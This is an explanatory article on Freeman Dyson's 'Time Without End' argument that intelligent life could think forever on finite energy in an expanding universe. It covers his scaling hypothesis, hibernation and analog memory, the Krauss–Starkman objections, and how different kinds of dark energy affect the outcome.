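# Freeman Dyson's "Time Without End": can intelligence think forever in an expanding universe?

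## How did Dyson get endless thought from a finite store of energy?

In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether intelligent life could think forever in a universe that expands and cools without limit. He calculated that it could, using only a finite store of energy. In his scheme, a society lowers its temperature as the universe cools, thinks more slowly, and sleeps for a growing share of the time.

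The older expectation was that the universe would end in heat death. The second law of thermodynamics implies that temperature differences tend to even out, and an engine can do work only where there is a temperature difference. In *A Dying Universe*, Adams and Laughlin (1997) trace this worry to Helmholtz and Clausius in the 1850s and 1860s, who argued that once the whole universe has one temperature, nothing in it can do work and it "runs down". An expanding universe avoids this classical heat death because its temperature keeps changing, but it might still lose all capacity for work, which Adams and Laughlin call cosmological heat death.

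Cosmologists in the 1970s mostly considered two futures. A closed universe stops expanding and collapses after a finite time. An open universe expands forever, and the temperature of its background radiation, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang, falls from about 3 kelvin today towards zero. In a 1978 *Omni* interview, which Davis published as *Freeman Dyson on the Future of the Universe*, Dyson described the choice as being fried or frozen. He found no way to think forever in a closed universe and concentrated on the open one.

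Astronomers have since learned that the expansion is speeding up, and they call the cause dark energy. According to *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia chapter, dark energy became dominant once matter had thinned out enough for its gravity to weaken. The simplest form of dark energy is a cosmological constant, whose density never changes. Dyson assumed no dark energy. When he wrote, as Noyes and Lindesay observe in *Scientific Eschatology* (2005), nobody had observational evidence for a cosmological constant, so he had no reason to include one.

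Dyson was arguing against Steven Weinberg, who had closed *The First Three Minutes* (1977), a popular book on the early universe, with the remark "The more the universe seems comprehensible, the more it also seems pointless." Dyson complained that Weinberg spent 150 pages on the first three minutes and five on the entire future. He thought the end of the universe deserved the same quantitative treatment as its beginning, and that nobody could calculate that end without allowing for what intelligent life might do.

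In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued, in work Dyson did not cite, that erasing one bit of information at temperature T produces at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, put this minimum at 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature and note that present computers use about a billion times more. The principle helps Dyson's scheme because the minimum is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin it is a hundredth of its value at 300 kelvin.

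### Colder thoughts are cheaper thoughts

Dyson's whole calculation assumes that consciousness depends only on how the molecules in a brain are arranged, rather than on the particular molecules. He asked whether a copy of his brain, with the same structure but made of other materials, would think it was him. If the molecules matter, life needs liquid water and a steady supply of energy to stay warm, and it ends when its galaxy's fuel runs out. Dyson adopted the assumption that only structure matters as a working hypothesis because, he said, he was a philosophical optimist, which is a candid reason but not an argument that the assumption is true.

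If structure is enough, life can move into whatever body suits a cold universe. Dyson mentioned sentient computers and a cloud of charged dust grains that hold together and signal to one another by electromagnetic forces, an idea from Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. One reason he took the dust seriously was that, on the assumption he thought most likely, quantum tunnelling eventually turns larger solid objects into black holes, leaving only grains less than about 100 microns across after some 10^(10^26) years. Two decades later, in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) defined life as a material system that acquires, stores, processes and uses information to organize its activities, a definition broad enough to cover all these cases.

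To calculate anything he needed a rule that would hold for every such body, and he proposed the biological scaling hypothesis. Take a creature and make a copy in which every energy is smaller by one factor, λ. Lower the temperature of its surroundings by the same factor. The hypothesis is that the copy is alive, has exactly the same experiences, and lives through them more slowly by the factor λ. Dyson wrote the condition as

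H_c = λ U H U^-1

where H is the creature's Hamiltonian, the mathematical object that fixes a system's possible energies and how its state changes. H_c is the Hamiltonian of the copy, and U is a transformation that matches the states of the original to those of the copy, so that the copy need not consist of the same stuff. The rule is plausible because energy and time appear as partners in the Schrödinger equation, which governs quantum systems: shrink all the energies a hundredfold, and the same sequence of states takes a hundred times as long. A copy of a person built for 3 kelvin would need a hundred seconds for a thought that takes the original one second.

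Applied to lizards, the hypothesis describes a series of different lizards, each built for its own temperature. Dyson warned against confusing this with what happens when an ordinary lizard is chilled. In that case, the lizard's metabolism falls exponentially with temperature.

Two consequences follow. One concerns the speed of thought. If experience runs at a rate proportional to temperature, then the right measure of a life is subjective time, which Dyson defined as

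u = f ∫ T dt

where T is now the creature's own temperature and f is a constant, 1/(300 kelvin-seconds). The constant makes u a count of "moments of consciousness", with a human at 300 kelvin having one moment per second. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), arrive at the same proportionality from the uncertainty principle: a change of state that involves an energy of about kT takes a time of at least about ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so the number of steps per second can rise only in proportion to T.

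The scaling hypothesis also has a consequence for energy, because it implies that a creature produces the same amount of entropy in each moment of consciousness, whatever its temperature. Dyson called this amount, measured in bits, the creature's complexity, Q. A human body gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, which works out at 10^23 bits per moment. For the whole of humanity he took 10^33. This measure overstates what thinking requires, since it also counts digestion. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999), doubted that awareness accounts for all of Q, though they still supposed that a civilization of conscious beings needs a minimum Q somewhere between 2^50 and 2^100 bits.

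The power a creature needs now takes one line. It has fT moments per second, each moment produces Q units of entropy, and each unit of entropy costs an energy of kT to get rid of. Multiplied together these give

power = kfQT^2

apart from a factor of ln 2 that comes from counting in bits. One factor of T is the price of entropy, the same T as in Landauer's principle, and the other is the speed of living. A society that cools to a tenth of its temperature thinks a tenth as fast on a hundredth of the power, so each thought costs a tenth of what it did.

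Suppose the temperature falls in proportion to 1/t. The number of thoughts then adds up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit, while the energy used adds up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which never reaches 2. Freese and Kinney show that if a society could choose its temperature freely, any temperature that falls as t^-a, with a greater than 1/2 and no greater than 1, would give infinitely many thoughts for a finite amount of energy.

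### Why cooling alone fails

Life has to stay warmer than the background radiation, because heat does not flow unaided from a colder body to a warmer one. This is the easy condition to meet. Life at 300 kelvin is about 100 times as warm as the background today, and in an open universe the background eventually cools in proportion to 1/t, at least as fast as any of the schedules above.

Getting rid of waste heat is harder. In empty space a society can only radiate it away, and Dyson proved that a radiator containing N electrons at temperature T cannot emit more electromagnetic power than

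2.84 N e^2 (kT)^3 / (m ħ^2 c^3)

where e and m are the charge and mass of the electron and c is the speed of light. He could not find this limit in the textbooks and derived it himself, from a rule that caps how strongly a given number of electrons can interact with light. Readers who remember that a hot black body radiates as the fourth power of its temperature may wonder about the cube. The fourth-power law holds for a radiator thick enough to absorb its own light, and Dyson's maximum applies to one so thin that light passes straight through. Other kinds of radiation offer no way round it. Krauss and Starkman point out that the emission of neutrinos and gravitational waves falls off even more steeply at low temperatures.

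So a society makes heat in proportion to T^2 and can shed it at best in proportion to T^3. As T falls, the cube shrinks faster than the square, and at some temperature the two are equal. Below it the society heats up faster than it can cool. Setting the two expressions equal gives the minimum,

T_min = (Q/N) × 10^-12 kelvin

in Dyson's figures, which later papers repeat. The number seems to contain a slip. His formula for it is (137/2.84) × (ħf/k) × (mc^2/k), and the constants multiply out to about 0.007 kelvin, some ten billion times more. The argument survives, since all it needs is that a minimum exists. For humanity Dyson took N to be the 10^42 electrons in the Earth's biosphere, so that Q/N is 10^-9 and the minimum is 10^-21 kelvin by his figure or about 10^-11 kelvin by the corrected one.

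A society at one of these extremely low temperatures would use very little power, but it would use that power constantly and eventually use up any finite store of energy. It also cannot keep lowering the minimum temperature. With finite resources, it cannot add electrons without end, and it cannot reduce Q indefinitely without ceasing to be the society it was. Dyson expected Q/N to rise as a society grew more sophisticated. He came to the "sad conclusion" that slowing down is not sufficient for indefinite survival.

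### Hibernation

Dyson's solution was for the society to hibernate periodically while its radiator kept shedding heat. During its active phase, the society is in thermal contact with the radiator, and both are at temperature T. During hibernation, the radiator stays at T, while the living part is much colder and its metabolism has practically stopped. If the society is awake for a fraction g of the time, its average heat output is multiplied by g, while the radiator's capacity stays the same. The condition on temperature therefore loosens from T > T_min to T > g × T_min.

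Dyson let g, the fraction of time life is awake, and T, its temperature, both fall in proportion to t^-a. The condition then never gets tighter, so if it holds at the start, it holds forever. It does hold at the start, when life is awake all the time at 300 kelvin, because that temperature is far above either value of the minimum.

The average rate of thought over sleeping and waking is fgT, which falls as t^-2a. Energy use is kfQgT^2, which falls as t^-3a. A rate that falls as a power of t has an infinite total over all future time if the power is 1 or less, and a finite total if it is more than 1. Endless thought therefore requires 2a to be no more than 1, and finite energy use requires 3a to be more than 1. Dyson took a between 1/3 and 1/2. A society that cools more slowly than this runs out of energy, and one that cools faster has only finitely many thoughts, however long it lasts. Krauss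 and Starkman reject his conclusion for every expanding universe, but they get the same range from the same integrals, so they dispute the assumptions behind the mathematics.

As an example, Dyson chose a = 3/8. Subjective time then grows as t^1/4, and the unused energy shrinks as t^-1/8. Suppose the universe is 10^8 times its present age. 10^8 raised to the power 3/8 is 1,000, so the society's temperature has dropped from 300 kelvin to 0.3 kelvin, and it is awake for one thousandth of the time. Even when awake, it thinks a thousand times more slowly than people do now. Including the sleep, it has a moment of consciousness about once every twelve days. It has used 90% of its energy, but the remaining 10% is enough for an endless amount of subjective time.

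| Age of the universe, in present ages | Temperature | Share of time awake | Energy left | Subjective time since now, in moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 K | all | 100% | 0 |
| 10^8 | 0.3 K | one thousandth | 10% | about 10^20 |
| 10^16 | 0.0003 K | one millionth | 1% | about 10^22 |

The last tenth of the energy can still support plenty of thought, because the energy needed for each thought falls faster than the store does. Between the second and third rows, the society uses a tenth of the energy it used between the first and second, yet has a hundred times as many thoughts.

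The total energy needed is modest. With a = 3/8, a society uses as much energy over its whole infinite future as it would in eight times the present age of the universe at today's rate. For humanity, Dyson calculated this as 6 × 10^37 erg (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule), "about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours". The sun gives out 3.8 × 10^33 erg per second, so the figure is actually closer to four and a half hours of sunlight. He added that the resources of a galaxy could forever support a society some 10^24 times more complex than humanity.

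Dyson's society can think forever on a finite store of energy because it keeps cooling, and a thought takes less energy at a lower temperature. In Dyson's worked case, the temperature has fallen to an eighth by the time the remaining energy has halved, so half the energy is enough for four times as many thoughts. Popular accounts often give a simpler version, in which each waking period uses half of the remaining energy, so the store never runs out and there are infinitely many waking periods. This series is not in Dyson's paper, and it would not allow endless thought by itself. At a constant temperature, every thought would take the same amount of energy, so each period would hold half as many thoughts as the one before and the total would be finite. Halving the energy works only if the energy needed per thought also falls by at least half from one period to the next.

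### Memory, messages and missing hardware

An endless series of thoughts might still just repeat the same few. Dyson considered immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory", since a mind would eventually have to erase every trace of its origins to make room for anything new. Digital memory cannot solve the problem because it stores information in discrete units, and a society with a finite amount of matter has only enough atoms to build a finite number of units.

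Instead of digital memory, Dyson suggested analog memory, which records information in a quantity that varies continuously. His example was the angle between two stars. The memory holds as many bits as there are significant binary digits in the measured angle, and that number grows in proportion to log t as the expanding universe carries the stars apart. Precise measurements of atomic frequencies could in principle serve the same purpose. The capacity grows without limit, but very slowly. In Dyson's worked example, subjective time grows as t^1/4, which eventually outpaces any logarithm, so the society would keep a permanent record of an ever smaller share of its experience. Dyson granted that such a memory would severely limit how fast anyone could gain lasting knowledge, and claimed only that it would not rule out new knowledge altogether.

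In his last lecture, Dyson applied similar reasoning to radio. He estimated that two distant societies could exchange an unlimited number of bits using a finite amount of energy, and that a society using the output of a sun-like star could keep permanent channels open to about 10^22 other stars.

Dyson designed no transmitter or receiver, and said he had shown only that a system with his specifications did not obviously contradict known physics. He also asked whether anything could do the work of muscle, nerve, eye or brain at extremely low temperatures, and wrote that he had no answers. In an *Omni* interview with Davis, he pictured charged grains, probably of iron, but said he had not "the faintest idea" what would correspond to a muscle or a nerve synapse. He described the scaling hypothesis as purely theoretical and impossible to test by experiment at the time.

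Dyson also assumed that protons never decay. If they do, all matter eventually turns into radiation, and neither a radiator nor a cloud of dust can last forever. He called this the most serious uncertainty about the fate of the universe and set it aside for simplicity. Before the paper went to press, he added a note that, since the lectures, physicists had produced "a spate of papers" on theories in which the proton is unstable.

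## Would the scheme work even if the universe kept cooling?

In 1999 Krauss and Starkman sent Dyson a paper arguing that nobody can think forever in any expanding universe, whether or not the expansion accelerates. Dyson was delighted, and wrote in the abstract for his NASA Goddard talk that year, *Life in the Universe*, "It is much better to be contradicted than to be ignored." Some of their objections require a cosmological constant, but others apply even to the universe Dyson had in mind, which keeps cooling towards absolute zero. The latter concern energy, alarm clocks, waste heat, memory and the lowest energy states of matter, and the outcome of the dispute came to depend on the energy states.

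### Collecting energy

An infinite universe may contain infinite energy, but a civilization has to collect it, and expansion keeps thinning it out. When the universe doubles in size, the density of matter falls to one-eighth of its earlier value. The energy density of light falls to one-sixteenth, because expansion also stretches the waves.

Only gravity could draw in distant matter, because the electric forces from positive and negative charges cancel. Krauss and Starkman argue that an object's gravity can overcome the expansion only out to a limited distance, so in an open universe the mass within reach is finite. The exception is a universe balanced exactly between expansion and collapse, where ever larger clumps keep forming. In a 1999 *Scientific American* article, they estimate that most of the accessible matter in that case would fall into black holes after about 10^33 years, along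 with any inhabitants. Travelling to collect matter is no better, since expansion slows a moving ship and the crew must burn what they gather to keep up speed.

Radiation does arrive by itself, at the speed of light. Krauss and Starkman gave the collector the best terms they could think of. It might be a black hole, or a machine that turns everything it catches into more machine, so that its catching area grows as the square of the energy E it already holds. Its energy then grows as

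dE/dt = γ E^2 t^(-8/n)

where γ is a constant and n describes how quickly the dominant form of energy thins out. For an open universe at late times n is 2, and the last factor is t^-4. That factor shrinks so fast that E levels off at a finite value, unless the collector starts with roughly ten thousand times the mass of the visible universe.

They also considered cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of concentrated energy that expansion does not dilute along their length. They argued that if life could cut and consume such strings, the same process would happen naturally, because black holes would form along the strings and absorb them.

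None of this undermines Dyson's scheme, which assumed a finite supply of energy from the beginning. Krauss and Starkman themselves say that the finite supply could support creatures with our present metabolism for more than 10^50 years.

Barrow and Hervik (2003), in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, found a possible way round the shortage. They studied open universes that expand slightly faster in some directions than in others. Light travelling in different directions then cools at different rates, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. They calculated that it could process an unlimited amount of information, even if the unevenness were arbitrarily small and the engine's efficiency fell slowly towards zero. A cosmological constant, or any lasting repulsive form of energy, would smooth out the unevenness too quickly. Their total is for a region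 that expands with the universe, however, and the same formula gives a finite total for an engine of fixed physical size. A civilization would therefore have to draw power from an ever larger region, which is the difficulty Krauss and Starkman describe.

### Who wakes the sleepers?

A hibernating society needs a way to wake up. Its members could sleep in shifts so that someone is always awake, but this would work only for a while, because the share of time each member can spend awake keeps shrinking. Eventually their shifts can't cover all the time, so everyone is asleep at once at times, and something else has to track when to wake them.

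An ordinary clock uses power continuously. Krauss and Starkman point out that, under the scaling hypothesis, the clock's own complexity gives it a minimum working temperature. It cannot avoid this limit by hibernating, because it would need another clock to wake it.

A better clock would use no energy between alarms. In *Scientific American*, Krauss and Starkman describe one in which two small balls start far apart, move slowly towards each other and ring a bell when they collide. For a longer sleep, the society releases them at a lower speed. Eventually the balls may miss each other, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle nobody can fix both the position and the speed of a ball exactly.

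This limit is a long way off and depends on the size of the clock. The uncertainty in the position of a freely moving ball grows at least as fast as the square root of the waiting time. For one-kilogram balls a metre apart, it becomes as large as the gap between them after about 10^26 years, and a wider gap postpones the problem. Krauss and Starkman allow that some clocks might stay above the quantum limit forever, but add that nobody has proposed a mechanism that could do this reliably on finite energy.

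They also claim that a clock would exhaust the whole store even if it used energy only when it rang. That follows if every alarm must use at least some fixed amount of energy. But if an alarm uses a fixed multiple of kT, as a thought does in Dyson's scheme, then alarms use less energy as the society cools. If the society also has the same number of thoughts each time it wakes, the alarms add a fixed percentage to the energy used for thinking, and the total stays finite. So this part of the objection depends on the argument about energy states below.

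A harder problem is that the clock could break down. A clock made of finitely many particles has some chance of failing during each sleep, when nobody is awake to repair it. Over infinitely many sleeps, it is certain to fail unless that chance shrinks fast enough that all the chances add up to a finite number. Cold suppresses failures caused by heat, but quantum tunnelling can still break the clock even at absolute zero, and is more likely to do so during longer sleeps. Krauss and Starkman apply the same reasoning to the sleepers' bodies.

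Dyson seems never to have answered the point about clocks. His 2001 essay does not mention them, and neither Krauss and Starkman's account of his letters nor Krauss's later essay for Creative Nonfiction, *The Illusion of Immortality in a Physical Universe*, reports an answer. The nearest thing to a reply is Dyson's remark, quoted in Brooks (1999), *Receding stars will leave us out in the cold*, that "quantum fluctuations are unimportant" for dust grains floating freely in space. That might protect a sleeping cloud, but it does not provide a timer. However, Krauss and Starkman have not proved that every possible clock must fail.

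### Shedding heat into an empty sky

In an open universe the density of background photons eventually falls as t^-3. Krauss and Starkman calculate that a body of finite size will therefore only ever absorb a finite number of them. After some date it will probably never absorb another, and it will have lost thermal contact with its surroundings.

Losing the surrounding heat bath looks harmless for hibernation, because Dyson's society needs to send heat out and can radiate it into a sky that returns none. The loss matters more for a kind of computing that needs such a bath, which Dyson's scheme does not use.

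Krauss and Starkman's stronger point is that Dyson's formula for the radiator's maximum power fails once the wavelength of the heat radiation is much larger than the radiator. The thermal energy kT is then smaller than the spacing E between the radiator's energy levels, and emission drops by a factor of about e^(-E/kT). In Dyson's worked example, the society is at 0.0003 kelvin when the universe is 10^16 times its present age, and its heat radiation has a typical wavelength of about ten metres. At 10^-11 kelvin, the wavelength is about 300,000 kilometres, more than twenty times the width of the Earth.

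The radiator therefore has to keep growing. On Dyson's schedule the wavelength increases as t^(3/8), more slowly than the universe expands, so there is always room. But the number of electrons is fixed, and they would have to work together as a radiator while drifting farther apart. Krauss and Starkman say only that this "presents its own challenges", and Dyson never designed such a radiator.

### Forgetting

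Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but other operations can in principle use less. In the early 1980s researchers realized that a computer could use arbitrarily little energy per step if it ran slowly enough, stayed in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings and never discarded information. This is called reversible computing, and it might seem to allow endless thought with almost no energy.

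Krauss and Starkman reply that an isolated society cannot stay in equilibrium with its surroundings, and that a finite memory fills up. A memory of B bits has 2^B possible states. A reversible computer that takes in nothing new passes through its states in a fixed order and must eventually return to its starting state. To take in new information, it has to erase old information, which dissipates at least the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle. They grant that an existence without erasure might be possible, "even nirvana", but they would not call it life.

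The energy needed for erasing is no problem for Dyson, because his energy budget already accounts for the entropy each thought produces. Repetition is more serious, since a society with finitely many possible states cannot have infinitely many different thoughts. His answer was the analog memory whose capacity grows as log t, which is slow but enough for the society to avoid repeating itself. Each added bit doubles the number of possible states, so a memory that gains one bit whenever the universe doubles in age has a number of states proportional to t. In Dyson's worked example, the number of thoughts grows more slowly, as t^(1/4).

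Noyes and Lindesay conclude that such a memory requires the system's entropy to have no upper limit. They find that Dyson's universe permits this because a fixed amount of energy can spread through an ever larger volume, although they expect the engineering to be daunting. Freese and Kinney expect memory to remain finite in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, since new material for building it moves out of reach. They conclude that life might then go on forever, but that no individual could live forever.

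### The bottom of the ladder

Krauss and Starkman's most general argument comes from quantum mechanics. A system confined to a finite space can have only certain energy levels, with a gap between the lowest and the next. Whenever the system erases information or gives off heat, it drops to a lower level, so doing this forever would require infinitely many levels. These could fit within a finite amount of energy if they crowded closer and closer together towards the bottom, but no finite system has levels like that. Photons that carry energy away do not add any levels, because the system cannot hold on to those photons.

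In *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not* (Overbye, 2002), Krauss said, "So you can only have a finite number of thoughts."

Even a tiny energy gap matters once a system is cold enough. A steel bar one metre long vibrates lengthwise at least 2,500 or so times a second. Below about 10^-7 kelvin, heat seldom supplies enough energy for even one quantum of that vibration. Dyson's society would reach that temperature when the universe was some 10^25 times its present age. Dyson accepted that a system whose thermal energy is far below its energy gap can neither absorb nor emit energy. It might keep some information in its lowest states, but it could no longer process any, and by his definition it would be dead.

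Dyson replied that this happens only to some kinds of life. He applied the distinction between digital and analog memory to life itself. He agreed with Krauss and Starkman about digital life, and about anything that keeps its information in devices of fixed size, but disagreed about a cloud of dust grains that grows as it cools.

Each grain in such a cloud has settled into its own lowest state and is internally at absolute zero. The temperature that matters is that of the grains' random motions. Electric and gravitational energies vary inversely with distance, so a cloud at a hundredth of the temperature is a hundred times as wide. The number of quantum states open to a grain depends on the room it has and on the range of its momentum. With R for the width of the cloud, momentum goes as the square root of temperature, which is R^(-1/2). Multiplying by R gives R^(1/2) for each direction in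 space, and three directions give

number of states per grain ∝ R^(3/2)

When the cloud is a hundred times wider, each grain therefore has a thousand times as many states available, despite the cold. Dyson concluded that the gap disappears and that the cloud behaves more and more as classical physics describes. The cloud keeps gaining available states and need never settle into the lowest one.

Dyson found some encouragement in a theorem by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who showed that a simple analog device can measure certain quantities that no digital computer can calculate. He acknowledged that the theorem has nothing to do with survival in the cold, but it made the advantage of analog life less surprising to him.

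Krauss and Starkman remained unpersuaded, writing in *Scientific American* that "over the long haul life is digital", but the disagreement had narrowed. In the Creative Nonfiction essay, Krauss accepts that a civilization could go on thinking on finite energy if the gaps between its energy levels kept shrinking, though he doubts that any system can do this. Overbye reports that Krauss responded to the cloud example by saying nobody knows whether such a life form can exist.

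Freese and Kinney defend Dyson in a different way. No quantum wave can be longer than the distance to the cosmic horizon, the limit beyond which signals cannot reach us, and this sets a lowest possible energy. If the horizon stays the same size, so does the lowest energy, and Krauss and Starkman are right. If the horizon keeps growing, lower energy states keep becoming available, and a system reaches the lowest one only after infinite subjective time. Freese and Kinney call the argument "obviously speculative" and are unsure whether such a system still counts as finite. The argument also needs Dyson's assumption that the thinker grows, because the energy gap of an object like a steel bar depends on its own length and not on the size of the horizon.

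### Could a cloud live like this?

The expansion of the universe would not pull Dyson's cloud apart. On his schedule, the cloud's width grows as t^(3/8), so its density falls as t^(-9/8). The density of the matter around it falls faster, as t^-3, so the cloud becomes increasingly dense relative to its surroundings.

Making the cloud expand is less simple than his essay suggests. A cloud held together by gravity or electric attraction has more total energy when it is wider and cooler. If it is left to radiate, it shrinks and heats up, as a young star does. To expand, it would therefore have to use some of its stored energy to push its grains apart. The energy required is finite, since it cannot exceed what it would take to scatter the cloud completely.

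The parts of Dyson's cloud could also stay in communication. The time light takes to cross the cloud grows as t^(3/8), and so does the length of a waking moment, so a message always takes the same fraction of a waking moment to cross. A 1999 post to an online discussion, *Re: Cold and Dark?*, quotes the physicist Frank Tipler's objection that life in an expanding universe must process information over larger and larger volumes until its opposite sides can no longer communicate. That may be true of a society that spreads out with the universe.

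The grains slow down more than the scaling hypothesis assumes. The time their motions take grows as R^(3/2), like the periods of planetary orbits, rather than as R. A cloud that thought by moving its grains would think more slowly when awake, but it would also produce less heat and need less sleep. The radiator can shed heat in proportion to T^3, and each thought produces heat in proportion to T, so the cloud's average rate of thought can still be proportional to T^2, as in Dyson's calculation.

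Errors are the main weakness. A digital machine has separate states, so it can correct a small disturbance by pushing the disturbed state back to the nearest correct one. In a system without gaps between states, small errors accumulate. The cloud could divide the possible positions of a grain into broad ranges and keep nudging each grain back to the middle of its range, using about kT of energy per correction. But it must avoid a fatal error through infinitely many thoughts, with only a fixed number of grains for storing spare copies. Encounters between grains would also gradually eject them from the cloud unless it steered them back. Dyson estimated that close encounters between stars will strip galaxies of their stars in this way in about 10^19 years. Neither he nor his critics calculated whether corrections could keep up forever.

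Part of the disagreement is also about what "finite" means. Dyson's cloud has finite matter and energy but no limit on its size. Krauss and Starkman's argument about energy levels is convincing for a system of fixed size, but they did not prove it for one that grows forever.

Few other physicists joined the debate. Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues (1999), in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, accepted Krauss and Starkman's analysis without adding to it, and concluded that an eternal civilization appears impossible "even in principle". Freese and Kinney thought Dyson's conclusions held wherever the horizon keeps growing. By 2001 Dyson had been arguing with Krauss and Starkman by e-mail for two years. He wrote that neither side had found an irreparable flaw in the other's calculations, that both were probably right given their different assumptions about life,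 and that neither had conceded.

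## Which cosmic futures would allow endless thought?

Dyson and his critics came to agree that thought cannot continue forever if a cosmological constant keeps the expansion accelerating forever. The universe would then stop cooling at a fixed temperature, and a finite store of energy would be enough for only finitely many thoughts. Overbye reported in 2002 that Dyson accepted this, and Vidal (2013), in *The Beginning and the End*, cites a 2004 text by Dyson for the same concession. Dyson still called himself an optimist. He told Overbye that the observations could be wrong, and that our descendants might rearrange the galaxies to keep more of them from disappearing. The prospects also change if dark energy thins out over time, or if the universe eventually collapses.

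### A temperature that stops falling

Under a cosmological constant, the distances between galaxies grow exponentially. Galaxies recede faster the farther away they are, reaching the speed of light at a distance that Krauss and Starkman put at about 18 billion light years. No signal we send today will ever reach anything now beyond this horizon, and nothing that happens there from now on will ever affect us. Scientific American's *The End of Cosmology?* compares such a universe to an inside-out black hole, with the matter trapped outside. Every 150 billion years, expansion stretches the light from galaxies beyond our own supercluster by another factor of 5,000. After a little more than two trillion years, even their gamma rays would have wavelengths longer than the distance to the horizon.

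The horizon also has a temperature. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that the edge of a black hole gives off faint heat radiation, and the same kind of calculation applies to the horizon of an accelerating universe. Its temperature is

T = ħH / (2πk)

where H is the expansion rate. A cosmological constant fixes H, so T never changes. For a horizon 18 billion light years away, this de Sitter temperature is about 2 × 10^-30 kelvin. The radiation left over from the Big Bang will cool to that level in a little over a trillion years, and after that the universe gets no colder.

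Dyson's scheme cannot work if there is a minimum temperature. Each moment of consciousness uses an energy of kTQ, so a minimum temperature sets a minimum energy per moment, and infinitely many moments need infinite energy. Hibernation can still postpone thoughts, but it can no longer reduce the energy each one needs. A refrigerator could keep a society colder than its surroundings, but running it would use more energy than the lower temperature saved. The horizon's radiation can't serve as a power source either. Krauss and Starkman point out that it will warm a cold body, but that cooling the body first takes more energy than anyone could recover.

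Dyson's growing dust cloud also fails if there is a cosmological constant. The constant's density stays the same while the cloud thins, so its repulsion eventually exceeds the cloud's own gravity. The cloud must either stop growing, which limits it to a finite number of states, or break apart.

On Dyson's example schedule, a society's temperature would reach the minimum when the universe was about 10^86 times its present age. By then the society would have had some 5 × 10^39 moments of consciousness and would have enough energy left for about 10^40 more. This estimate is optimistic, because heat radiation at the de Sitter temperature has a typical wavelength about eight times the distance to the horizon, and no radiator can be that large.

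In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated an upper limit on how much thinking anyone could do in such a universe. They imagined a civilization that sends out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn whatever matter they meet into radiation, for instance by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and beam the energy home. Only machines that stay within half the present distance to the horizon can get their energy back, so the civilization can use only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. Expansion weakens the returning beams by another factor of eight on average. The civilization therefore collects at most 1/64 of the energy of the matter now inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

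Krauss and Starkman divided this energy by kT ln 2, Landauer's minimum for one bit at the de Sitter temperature, and got 1.35 × 10^120 bits. If the machines instead computed where they are and sent back only their results, the total would be about a sixth as large, because each machine would have to finish before it lost contact. They add that if computing power kept doubling at its historical pace, it would reach the limit within 600 years.

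In Dyson's units, where humanity uses 10^33 bits per moment, the total is about 10^87 moments. At the current rate of one moment per second, that is about 10^79 years of human history. Freese and Kinney considered whether quantum computers could extend this. On an optimistic estimate, such computers could reduce the energy per thought from an amount proportional to Q to one proportional to the logarithm of Q. A society would then live enormously longer, but its total number of thoughts would still be finite, because dividing the energy per thought by a fixed number does not reduce it to zero.

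Some proposals rely on chance or on escape to another universe or region. Vaas (2006), in *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, notes that random fluctuations could in principle keep a civilization going for any finite length of time, though the odds fall steeply as the time grows. In a large enough universe, some civilization would outlast any given finite time, but this does not mean that any would last forever. Freese and Kinney mention escaping through a wormhole or moving into a universe made in a laboratory, though nobody knows whether either is possible.

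### Dark energy that thins out

Physicists describe dark energy by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. The same ratio is 0 for ordinary matter and 1/3 for light. The expansion accelerates if the dominant form of energy has w below -1/3. A cosmological constant has w of exactly -1. Dark energy with w between -1 and -1/3 thins out as space expands, but more slowly than matter does.

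Freese and Kinney asked what happens to the horizon's temperature in these cases. For constant w, the expansion rate obeys

dH/dt = -(3/2)(1 + w) H^2

If w is -1, the right-hand side is zero and H never changes. For any constant w between -1 and -1/3, H falls as 1/t, and the temperature of the horizon falls with it. Dyson's society needs to cool only as t^-a, with a between 1/3 and 1/2, so its surroundings eventually cool faster than it does. The scheme works again, even though the expansion is still accelerating.

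It is enough for w to differ slightly from -1. If w were -0.99 forever, the universe would be hard to tell from one with a cosmological constant, but the horizon would recede at about 1/66 of the speed of light. The dust cloud would also survive. On Dyson's schedule its density falls as t^(-9/8), while the density of this dark energy falls faster, as t^-2, so the repulsion becomes steadily less important.

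Memory is still a problem while the expansion accelerates. Dyson's analog memory, which stores information in the angle between two stars, would fail once the stars faded from view. Freese and Kinney expect memory to be finite, but a cloud that stores information in the positions of its own grains might avoid this limit, since it could keep growing inside a growing horizon. They did not consider that case.

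If w changes over time, the answer depends on what the dark energy is. One popular candidate is quintessence, a field that fills all of space and slowly loses energy, like a ball rolling down a very long slope. The shape of the slope is the field's potential, V. Freese and Kinney studied potentials of the form

V ∝ φ^n, with n negative

where φ is the strength of the field. The horizon temperature then falls as t^-q, where q = |n|/(4 + |n|). They required q to be more than 1/3, the slowest cooling for which Dyson's energy total stays finite, and this means that n must be below -2. With n = -4, for example, q is 1/2 and the society can think forever. With n = -1, q is only 1/5, and on Dyson's schedule it runs out of energy.

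Their condition is stricter than it needs to be because it assumes, as Dyson did, that a society stays awake for a share of the time proportional to its temperature. With n = -1, a society that sleeps more than that could let its temperature fall as t^(-1/5) and its waking share as t^(-4/5). Its average rate of thought would then fall as t^-1, which adds up to infinity, and its energy use as t^(-6/5), which adds up to a finite amount.

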